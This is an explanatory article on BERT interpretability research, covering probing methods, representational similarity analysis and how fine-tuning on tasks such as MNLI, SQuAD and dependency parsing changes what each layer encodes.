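# How fine-tuning changes the linguistic information in BERT's layers

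## BERT, fine-tuning and the layers of the pretrained model

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. A small program added to BERT can use those vectors to classify the text, compare it with another text or find an answer in it. BERT is normally trained in two stages. Pretraining needs only plain text, and fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to one labelled task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

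Most of what researchers know about BERT's layers concerns the model before fine-tuning. In 2019 several groups reported that information about single words and grammar was mostly in the lower and middle layers, with information about meaning higher up. Fine-tuning updates the weights in every layer, so the fine-tuned model may not keep this arrangement. BERT is an old model, but no other has had its layers studied so closely. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models and found that BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%.

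### From text to vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights. Most studies of BERT's layers use BERT-base.

The input is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". Every input starts with a [CLS] token, and when a task involves a pair of texts, a separator token divides them. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds two more vectors, one for the token's position and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text. The sum is the embedding layer, or layer 0.

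Each of the 12 layers takes in the whole set of vectors and outputs a new set of the same size. Within a layer, self-attention computes how much weight each token should give to every token in the input, both left and right, and combines their contents using those weights. A small network then transforms each result separately. At layer 0, the vector for "bank" contains no information about the surrounding words. A few layers up, it differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. A token's representation at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for it. Layers 1–4 are the lower layers, 5–8 the middle and 9–12 the upper.

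Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks. In the main task, the model predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from their context. If "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", a mask symbol replaces it 80% of the time, a random word such as "apple" replaces it 10% of the time, and it stays unchanged the remaining 10%. Because unmasked tokens may also have to be predicted, the model needs a representation informed by context for every token. In the other task, the model uses the top-layer [CLS] vector to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. Neither task uses grammatical labels, so any grammatical information in the layers is a by-product of learning to predict words.

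### Fine-tuning and its tasks

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adds a new output layer. For a sentence task with K labels, this layer is a matrix of K × 768 weights, so two labels add 1,536 weights to the 110 million pretrained ones. The matrix multiplies the top-layer [CLS] vector, and a softmax function turns the K results into probabilities. Training then passes the error on each batch of labelled examples back through all 12 layers and adjusts every weight slightly.

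Fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate and far fewer updates than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes over the data (epochs) at a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005, down from 0.0001 in pretraining. For the sentence tasks, they used three epochs in batches of 32, which amounts to about 37,000 updates on the largest dataset in the table below and about 330 on the smallest, compared with a million in pretraining.

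Six tasks recur in studies of fine-tuned BERT. All except SQuAD belong to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Task | Input | What the model predicts | Examples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Two sentences | Whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither | 392,000 |
| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | Whether they ask the same thing | 363,000 |
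| SQuAD | A question and a Wikipedia passage | Where in the passage the answer starts and ends | 100,000 |
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Whether it is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| CoLA | A sentence | Whether it is acceptable English | 8,500 |
| MRPC | Two sentences from online news | Whether they mean the same | 3,500 |

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) added dependency parsing to these tasks. In dependency parsing, the model links each word to the word it depends on. For example, in "the dog chased the cat", "dog" attaches to "chased" as its subject. They fine-tuned for longer than usual, 20 epochs, and used a larger output classifier that scores pairs of words. Parsing contrasts usefully with the other tasks because it trains the model directly on the kind of information that layer studies look for.

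### Probes and their baselines

Researchers cannot tell by looking at a list of 768 numbers whether it encodes a part of speech, so they train a probe. They freeze BERT so that training doesn't change its representations to suit the probe. They then run sentences through it, collect the vectors from a given layer, and train a small classifier to predict "noun", "verb" and so on from those vectors alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, part of speech is decodable from that layer.

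A probe can score well with little help from BERT's layers, partly because a word alone often reveals its part of speech. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that a probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, where it has no context. The probe is also a trained model, and *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a conventional probe leaves it unclear whether the classifier finds the information in the vectors or learns the task itself.

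A probe score needs to be compared with a baseline. Merchant and colleagues used two, the embedding layer alone and an untrained BERT with random weights. Their scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. On part of speech, the pretrained model scored 97.5, the embedding layer 88.5 and the random model 83.9. On coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the scores were 95.7, 89.9 and 89.6, so a score of 90 would be almost no evidence that pretraining had added information about coreference. On classifying the relation between two terms, the pretrained model scored only 79.5, but the baselines scored 58.8 and 39.0, so this result is stronger evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

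Probes can predict some properties more accurately from an untrained model with random weights than from the pretrained one. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes to predict sentence length. At layer 12, the probe was right 69.5% of the time on the pretrained model and about 91% of the time on the untrained one. They suggest that training adds more complex information to the upper layers at the expense of simple properties like sentence length.

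Sentence length can also make BERT seem to encode more grammar than it does, because many grammatical properties correlate with length. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) compared probes for 68 sentence features with a baseline that used only sentence length. For features describing the shape of the parse tree, the probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.78, and the baseline's at 0.70. The gap was much wider for vocabulary richness, at 0.78 against 0.23.

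### The layer studies of 2019

Tenney and colleagues took their tasks from the stages of a traditional language-processing system, which tags words first, then parses the sentence, then works out who did what to whom. For each task they trained a series of probes (of a type that labels a stretch of text or a pair of stretches). Probe number ℓ could draw on layers 0 to ℓ. The gain from one probe to the next, Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1), estimates what layer ℓ adds, and averaging the layer numbers with these gains as weights yields the task's "expected layer":

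expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at layer 1.

Part-of-speech information appeared earliest in the network, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The main results are for BERT-large, but the 12-layer model showed the same general order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while more semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network.

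The probes can also trace a single sentence through the layers of BERT-base, such as "saturday 's incident was the sixth petro basque spill this year". At layer 2, the part-of-speech probe's label for "basque" stabilises as a proper noun. At layers 3 and 4, the phrase probe's label for "petro basque" changes from an ordinary noun phrase to a noun group inside a larger phrase. From layer 3 onwards, the entity probe's leading labels are an organisation and a national or religious group, with neither clearly ahead. In this example, the information emerges in the textbook order of word, phrase and then entity type.

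Other sentences don't follow this order. In one that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe at first labels Toronto a city. It switches to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role probe has identified Toronto as the thing that got "smoked". Tenney and colleagues therefore claim that the order holds on average over many sentences, not in every sentence.

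Jawahar and colleagues probed the 12-layer model with ten sentence-level tasks, using the [CLS] vector from one layer at a time. The probes recovered sentence length best from layer 3 and the presence of particular words best from layer 4. Accuracy on the syntactic tasks peaked at layer 6 (depth of the parse tree), layer 7 (sequence of top-level phrases) and layer 9 (whether two neighbouring words had been swapped). The team summarised the pattern as surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. However, Devlin and colleagues note that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning, so these probes may understate what the token vectors contain.

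A further experiment, on subject-verb agreement, shows the effect of depth more directly. Jawahar and colleagues used a probe to predict from a masked verb's vector whether the verb should be singular or plural. With no other noun between subject and verb, accuracy rose only from 90.9% at layer 1 to 95.7% at layer 8. With one intervening noun of the opposite number, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", it rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8, then fell to 62.8% at layer 12.

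### How well the ordering has held up

The evidence that BERT's top layers encode semantic information was weak from the start. Of the five tasks that Jawahar and colleagues called semantic, only one, detecting a randomly replaced noun or verb, had its best performance at layer 12. Performance on the others peaked at layers 6, 7, 9 and 9, among the peaks for the syntactic tasks. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, called the conclusion surprising for that reason, though they found wide agreement across studies that syntax is most prominent in the middle layers.

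Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, statistically tested the claim that BERT's layers follow the order surface, syntax, semantics. They measured the rank correlation between each task's best layer in Jawahar and colleagues' data and its expected place in that order, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.60 for all ten tasks and 0.27 without the two surface tasks. They also objected to Tenney and colleagues' analysis, on the grounds that an average layer means little when information is spread across the whole network, and that every task showed its largest single gain within the first four of 24 layers. They judged the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". In their view, the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running side by side through all the layers. Similarly, when Miaschi and colleagues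 had earlier grouped their 68 features by how probe scores changed from layer to layer, the groups did not match the traditional linguistic levels.

Newer work supports parts of the ordering. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which covers only syntax, finds that small phrases, such as a subject noun phrase, become decodable in lower layers than the structure linking the main verb to its dependents. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, use no probes and instead look for tokens whose direction predicts the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. In early layers, these are mostly function words such as "the". Setting the strong early ones to zero cut the accuracy of a BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech from 91% to below 10% but had little effect on semantic tasks, while zeroing the late ones mainly hurt the semantic tasks. The drop in tagging accuracy probably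 overstates how much syntax depends on the early tokens, since a tagger must label every token, including the zeroed ones.

It seems safe to conclude only that surface information is easiest to extract from BERT's lower layers and much syntactic information from around the middle layers, and that semantic information is not clearly concentrated in any part of the model.

### Moved, decodable, in need of change, used

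Claims that fine-tuning "changes" or "preserves" a layer can mean four different things, and each calls for its own measurement.

- **Has the layer moved?** Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how the pretrained and the fine-tuned model arrange the same set of tokens. It registers any change in the arrangement, whether or not the change has to do with language.
- **Is the information decodable?** A probe on the fine-tuned layer answers this for one property at a time.
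- **Does the layer need to change?** Partial freezing holds the lowest k layers at their pretrained weights and fine-tunes the rest. If the task score stays up, those layers could have stayed as they were.
- **Does the model use the information?** This takes an intervention: remove or alter the information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

Graichen and colleagues found interventional methods in only 19% of the work they reviewed, and they stress that decoding a feature does not show that the model uses it to make predictions. Consistent with this, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that, across 32 models, the accuracy of syntax probes did not predict how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a matched ungrammatical one.

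In experiments by Merchant and colleagues, a probe could name the dependency relation between two given words with an F1 of 95.5 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for parsing still changed the representations from layer 4 or 5 upwards, and freezing layers hurt parsing sooner than it hurt MNLI or SQuAD. Part of the explanation may be that the probe is given the two words and only has to name their relation, whereas a parser must also find which words belong together.

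Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the layers little below the very top, and scores held up until freezing reached the last two layers. Syntax also remained decodable, with no probe in the main suite losing more than 2.2 points. However, earlier error analyses cited by Merchant and colleagues suggest that such models don't make much use of syntax, and instead rely on shortcuts such as the number of words the two sentences share.

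## How far each layer moves from its pretrained state

After fine-tuning, BERT's weights are still very close to their pretrained values. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, compared the self-attention weights of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on eight GLUE tasks. The angular distance between them was at most 0.027, on a scale where unrelated sets of weights are 0.5 apart. Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in a layer's representations, so most studies of how far layers move compare representations instead of weights.

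### Representational similarity analysis

Merchant and colleagues measured movement with RSA, a method from neuroscience for comparing brain activity with computational models. It has three steps:

1. Feed the same texts to the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and select the same n tokens in both.
2. Within each model, take the tokens' vectors at one layer and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. For vectors u and v, this is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
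3. Each model now has a list of n(n − 1)/2 similarities. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is the layer's RSA score.

Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens, so each list contained about 12.5 million similarities.

This example shows the arithmetic with three tokens: "superb" and "film" from a positive review, and "dreadful" from a negative one. The table gives invented similarities between them for the pretrained model and for two possible results of fine-tuning.

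| Pair | Pretrained | Slightly changed | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, dreadful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| superb, film | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| dreadful, film | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each column has a mean of 0.5. Subtracting it leaves (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) for the pretrained model, (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) for the slightly changed one and (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2) for the rearranged one. The correlation between two of these columns is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. Its value with the pretrained model is 0.18 / √(0.24 × 0.14) = 0.98 for the slightly changed model and −0.06 / √(0.24 × 0.14) = −0.33 for the rearranged one. The two adjectives are closest to each other in the pretrained model, but in the rearranged one "superb" is closest to "film", which comes from the same favourable review.

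As a rule of thumb, *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) treats scores from 0.8 to 1 as fairly similar and scores below 0.5 as dissimilar. Several later studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of RSA. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) places the two methods in the same family because both compare pairs of inputs within each model and then compare the resulting tables.

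### Changes that RSA misses

Some changes have no effect on the score. If fine-tuning rotated all of a layer's vectors together, every number in them could change, but the angles between them would not. Changing the vectors' lengths also has no effect, because cosine similarity depends only on the angles. Even the angles can change without lowering the score, as long as the new similarities are an increasing linear function of the old ones. If the pretrained similarities in the example became 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65, all three tokens would be more alike, but the correlation would still be 1.

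A high RSA score is therefore weak evidence that particular information has survived. A property that depends on a few directions in the 768-dimensional space may contribute little to the cosines, so fine-tuning could erase it while the score stayed high. A low score can also mislead, because RSA, as Merchant and colleagues warn, is sensitive to signals that have no bearing on the model's behaviour. To reduce this problem, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task and averaged the scores.

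A large movement also does not show that a layer is important for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four text-generating models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to its answers. Which layers had the most important components was largely unrelated to which layers had changed most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found a similar mismatch in the weights. The changes grew towards the upper layers, but the size of the change in the middle layers correlated best with improved performance.

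### How far down the changes reach

Merchant and colleagues first compared the models on single sentences from Wikipedia. For all three of their tasks, the layers closest to the input changed very little and most of the movement was near the top. The tasks differed in how far down it reached:

- **MNLI** changed the model least. The second-to-last layer still scored 0.84 against the pretrained model.
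- **SQuAD** left the representations close to the pretrained ones through layer 7, after which the score fell steeply.
- **Dependency parsing** reached deepest, to layers 4 and 5.

These comparisons leave out the last layer, where the score depends heavily on the form of the task's output. Besides syntax, the parser's longer training and larger output classifier may contribute to the depth of its changes.

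The MNLI score of 0.84 mostly describes the vectors of ordinary words, because a random sample of tokens contains few [CLS] tokens. MNLI's classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, which may have moved much further. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, provides some evidence for this. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA to compare ALBERT's [CLS] vectors before and after fine-tuning on RTE, a small dataset for the same kind of task as MNLI. In the later layers, the fine-tuned vectors were highly dissimilar to those of every pretrained layer, so the information had not simply shifted up or down by a layer or two.

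Other measures also show more change in the higher layers. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, studied the 24-layer BERT-large on MNLI, MRPC and SST-2. They measured distance by how well linear combinations of the pretrained model's dimensions correlate with linear combinations of the fine-tuned model's. The distance was greater in the higher layers, and attention patterns also changed mainly in the last layers. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) used another distance on a BERT fine-tuned on Yelp reviews and found significant change only in the later layers. This agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is an artefact of RSA.

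### Larger changes on in-domain input

Merchant and colleagues repeated the comparison with the kind of input each model was fine-tuned on. They gave the MNLI model sentence pairs from MNLI, and the SQuAD model questions with their passages. The changes were again concentrated in the top layers but were much larger than on isolated Wikipedia sentences.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the models had not seen the in-domain texts in fine-tuning, and using the training texts instead did not significantly change the result. The format of two texts joined by a separator is not the main cause either, because the pattern was similar with only the first sentence of each MNLI pair or only the SQuAD question. Subject matter is a doubtful explanation for SQuAD, because its passages themselves come from Wikipedia. The presence of a question may matter more.

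The mathematics of training makes it plausible that one set of changed weights could affect some texts much more than others. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input vector x into Wx. In plain gradient descent, the total change to W is a sum of terms of the form δxᵀ, one for each training input, where δ is the correction to Wx computed from the error. This changes the output for a new input x′ by the sum of the terms δ(x·x′). The change is large if x′ points in a similar direction to many of the training inputs, and small if it is nearly at right angles to them. BERT's optimiser rescales the change to each weight, so the formula is only approximate for BERT.

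Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the representations of text from its own domain, while on other text the model still behaves more like the pretrained one. They measured their figure of 0.84 for MNLI on this other text, where the changes are relatively small. A researcher who compares the two models only on general text will therefore underestimate how far the fine-tuned model has moved on text from the fine-tuning domain.

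### The movement of label clusters

RSA gives every pair of tokens the same weight, whatever their grammatical category. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, instead grouped tokens by label, such as nouns or verbs. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on part-of-speech tagging, identifying the dependency relation between two words, and two tasks about the meaning of prepositions.

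In all four tasks, the tokens with each label formed a single cluster that a flat boundary could separate from any other cluster. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between two clusters as the widest gap between them, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances for n labels. They then correlated the distances in the fine-tuned model with those in the pretrained one. The procedure resembles RSA, but it compares gaps between clusters instead of cosines between tokens.

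They also tracked how the centre of each cluster moved, and projected the movements onto two dimensions for plotting. For part-of-speech tagging, the movements in layer 2 ranged from −1 to 3 on one axis and from −3 to 3 on the other. In layer 12, they ranged from −12 to 13 and from −12 to 8. These ranges are only roughly comparable, because vectors in different layers may differ in length. In the lower layers, the clusters moved in only a few directions and mostly together, which does little to separate them. In layer 12, they moved in many different directions, and every cluster's distance to its nearest neighbour increased.

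Even so, the distances in the upper layers had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the original ones. Zhou and Srikumar take this to mean that fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement of the labels and changes even the higher layers only "slightly". This seems too strong for the lowest correlations, because at 0.5 the original distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The upper layers keep a recognisable version of the original arrangement, but many of the distances may be quite different.

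### Vanishing gradients as an explanation

Zhou and Srikumar say their analysis does not explain why the higher layers change more than the lower ones. Merchant and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients may be part of the reason. The gradient determines how training adjusts each weight to reduce the model's error. Training computes it from the output layer down, and it can shrink at each layer. If it is very small by the time it reaches the lower layers, they will hardly change. Merchant and colleagues did not measure the gradients to test this explanation.

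Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, measured gradients to find out why fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets sometimes fails, leaving a model no better than one that always guesses the most common label. In a failed run on RTE, the gradients vanished in the lower layers and remained large only near the top. In a successful run, the gradients were small for the first 70 updates, then grew until they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run.

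Vanishing gradients are probably not the main reason that changes concentrate near the top, because Mosbach and colleagues found the same pattern in successful runs, where the lower layers had received substantial gradients. They restored the pretrained weights of fine-tuned models layer by layer from the top, testing after each step how well the model predicted masked words. In failed and successful runs alike, restoring roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the original ability, although the successful models had lost much less of it.

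There is also a more general problem with the conjecture. BERT's optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly

α · m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. If all the gradients in a layer are ten times smaller, m is ten times smaller and v a hundred times smaller, so m/√v stays the same. Smaller gradients lead to smaller steps only when they are so tiny that ε dominates the denominator, which may have happened in the failed runs. Inconsistent gradients can also shorten the steps, because positive and negative values cancel out in m. A gradient that is merely weaker in the lower layers would not explain why they move less.

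### Other explanations

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose that the layers closest to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) have to change most to meet the demands of the new task. They studied language models newer than BERT, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA similarity to the pretrained model stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most near the top. These results fit the proposal but don't test it, because the layers closest to the loss also have the most layers beneath them.

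Evidence from BERT's weights is ambiguous. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that weights in deeper layers (those nearer the output) moved further than weights in shallower layers when they added up the absolute changes, but less far when they measured the angle between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Both can be true if the deeper layers' weights are larger to begin with. A layer's closeness to the loss also can't explain why MNLI, SQuAD and parsing differ, since it is the same for all three. In a newer language model, studied in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning for safety was an outright exception. It flipped three times as many internal features in layer 7 as in layer 22, while no other task flipped more in layer 7 than in layer 22.

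The representations could diverge more towards the top even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights equally. The output of layer 2 depends on the weights of only two layers above the embeddings, while the output of layer 12 depends on all 12, so the effects of the changes can accumulate. Hao and colleagues use this accumulation to explain their results. ALBERT allows a test of this because it uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning must change every layer's weights equally. Its later layers still became highly dissimilar to those of the pretrained model. Accumulation can therefore produce at least some of the pattern, although the same change in weights may also affect each layer differently because each receives different vectors.

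Fine-tuning's changes to BERT's lowest layers seem to contribute little. Hao and colleagues restored the pretrained weights of one layer at a time in a fine-tuned BERT-large. Restoring any of the lowest 11 layers barely altered the model's final representations, while restoring a higher layer had more effect. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) had already tested a larger change in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, restoring eight layers at once. The model still performed its task nearly as well with the bottom eight restored, but restoring the top eight sharply increased its error.

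The upper layers may also move further because fine-tuning has more of their pretraining to undo. During pretraining, the top layer has to produce vectors that the model can use to predict masked words, which a classifier doesn't need. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights of the top few layers of BERT-large with random ones before fine-tuning. The weights in the top layers generally moved less from a random start than from the pretrained one. If closeness to the loss alone determined how far those layers moved, their starting weights should have made little difference.

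The random start also raised the average score on RTE from 69.5 to 72.6, and on a version of MNLI with only 1,000 training examples from 52.2 to 66.4. With longer training, the difference on the small MNLI almost disappeared (67.5 against 68.8), which suggests that the pretrained top layers slow learning more than they limit it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers may be over-specialised for the pretraining task. Their evidence concerns the movement of weights in BERT-large on small datasets, so it may not fully apply to the representations of BERT-base.

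The demands of the new task probably matter too. Zhou and Srikumar were surprised that fine-tuning pushed the label clusters apart, because a simple classifier could already separate them in the pretrained model. But the usual training loss for a softmax classifier keeps falling as the gap between the correct label's score and the others widens. Training therefore continues to favour wider gaps even after the model classifies every example correctly, and the most direct way to widen them is in the top layer.

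What each output layer needs from BERT might also help explain the differences between tasks. MNLI's output layer uses one vector, SQuAD's scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer, and the parser's scores pairs of words throughout the sentence. The changes reached further down for SQuAD than for MNLI, and furthest for the parser. Three tasks with different training set-ups are too few to establish a connection, but neither gradient size nor distance from the loss would predict this pattern.

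The evidence so far favours a combination of accumulation, specialised upper layers and the requirements of the output over vanishing gradients. The effect of closeness to the loss is still hard to assess because the layer nearest the loss is also the last layer in all these comparisons. Attaching the output layer to layer 6 and fine-tuning would separate the two. If layer 6 then moved as far as layer 12 normally does, that would favour closeness to the loss as the explanation, whereas much less movement would favour the top layers' special role in pretraining. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned shortened versions of BERT in this way, but to estimate how many layers each task needs, not to compare how far the layers moved.

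## Whether syntactic and word-level information can still be read out

How much a layer changes during fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether linguistic information can still be decoded from it, so researchers also probe fine-tuned models directly. In BERT, they fairly consistently find that most information about words and syntax can still be decoded from somewhere in the model, and that the losses are mainly in the upper layers. The exceptions depend on the task and on which of the model's vectors the researchers probed.

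### The edge probe

An edge probe is a classifier that predicts a label for a span of words or a pair of spans. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probes to test for eight kinds of linguistic information with a single design. The table gives an example of each, taken from "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" unless the table shows another sentence.

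| Property | What the probe receives | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | Noun |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" | Verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | Subject |
| Entities | "Disney" | Organisation |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | Mary does the pushing |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" | Same thing |
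| Proto-roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | Mary is aware of the event, and similar attributes |
| Relations | "burst" and "pressure" in a sentence about a burst caused by water pressure | Cause and effect |

The probe averages the vectors in each span into one, using learned weights. A small two-layer network then turns this vector, or both vectors side by side if there are two spans, into a probability for each label. The probe receives no vectors from outside the spans, so it can get information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT's layers have already added it to the vectors inside the spans.

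Merchant and colleagues used a version of the probe whose input for each token combines all layers in the sum a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + … + a₁₂h₁₂, where h₀ to h₁₂ are the token's vectors at layers 0 to 12 and training sets the weights a₀ to a₁₂. This design is suited to testing what the model as a whole retains, but it can hide changes in single layers. If fine-tuning removed a property from layers 9–12 but left it in layer 6, training could shift the weights towards layer 6, and the score might hardly fall. The sum also includes the embedding layer, so if fine-tuning left the embeddings intact, even severe damage to higher layers would leave the score close to what the embeddings alone can achieve.

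### Edge-probe scores before and after fine-tuning

The next table gives the pretrained model's F1 score, then how much the scores of the three fine-tuned models and the two baselines differ from it. For constituents, the preprint and the published paper list the two baselines in opposite order, and the table uses the published order.

| Property | Pretrained | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Embeddings only | Random weights |
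|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 | −24.13 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
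| Proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

Scores vary by about 0.7 between fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model, and 13 of the 24 changes are no larger than that. For part of speech, the drops after MNLI and parsing are well within this range, but the drop after SQuAD is not. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because 21 of the 24 changes are losses. Some of the imbalance could arise because the three changes in each row are measured against the same pretrained score. If that score happened to be high, all three would look like losses.

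Merchant and colleagues conclude that most of the linguistic information is still available, because the changes are much smaller than the gaps between the pretrained model and the baselines. Compared with those gaps, though, some of the losses are less trivial than they look. Coreference falls by 1.22 after parsing, from a score of 95.72, which is about a fifth of the pretrained model's 5.82 lead over its own embeddings. The loss on semantic roles after SQuAD is also about a fifth of the corresponding lead, and no other loss in the table is a larger share. By this rough measure, the fine-tuned models keep more than three-quarters of what the layers had added to the embeddings.

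Fine-tuning on dependency parsing raised the score for constituents by 4.35 points but lowered the scores for coreference, proto-roles and relations by more than a point each. The score for dependencies hardly rose because, at 95.45, it had little room to improve. Merchant and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens information that is useful for the new task, such as information about phrases, and may lose information that contributes less.

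A probe's score could stay the same even if the information has become harder to extract. Merchant and colleagues tested for this with probes that measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This number is low when a probe learns to predict the labels accurately from few examples. Fine-tuning made very little difference for most properties. The only significant change came after fine-tuning on parsing, when the probe needed fewer examples to learn the dependency labels.

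### The structural probe

Edge probes predict one label at a time, so they don't test whether a layer encodes the structure of a whole sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe for this. It uses distances in the parse tree, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

A blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes immediately before "was", but the chef was out of food, not the store. In the parse tree, "chef" attaches directly to "was", while the path from "store" to "was" runs through "to", "ran" and "chef".

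| Pair | Words apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 6 | 1 |
| store, was | 1 | 4 |
| chef, store | 5 | 3 |

The probe is a matrix B, which maps each word's vector h to a new vector Bh. Training adjusts B so that, for every pair of words i and j in a sentence,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)) ≈ d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance in the tree. More precisely, it minimises the absolute difference between the squared distance and d(i, j), averaged over the pairs in each sentence. For the example, the squared distance should be close to 1 for "chef" and "was", and close to 4 for "store" and "was". The matrix can shrink or discard directions that have nothing to do with syntax, so the tree doesn't have to be visible in the distances between the original vectors.

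The distance is squared because squared distances can exactly match the number of links between words in a tree. If each link is a step of length 1, at right angles to the steps for all the other links, then by Pythagoras' theorem the four steps from "store" to "was" end at a distance of √4 = 2 from the start. The squared distance is 4, the number of links.

A second version of the probe predicts depth, the number of links between a word and the root of the tree ("was" in the example). Training adjusts B so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² is close to the depth of word i. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT but not for their baselines, so the probe does not learn to parse from just any word vectors.

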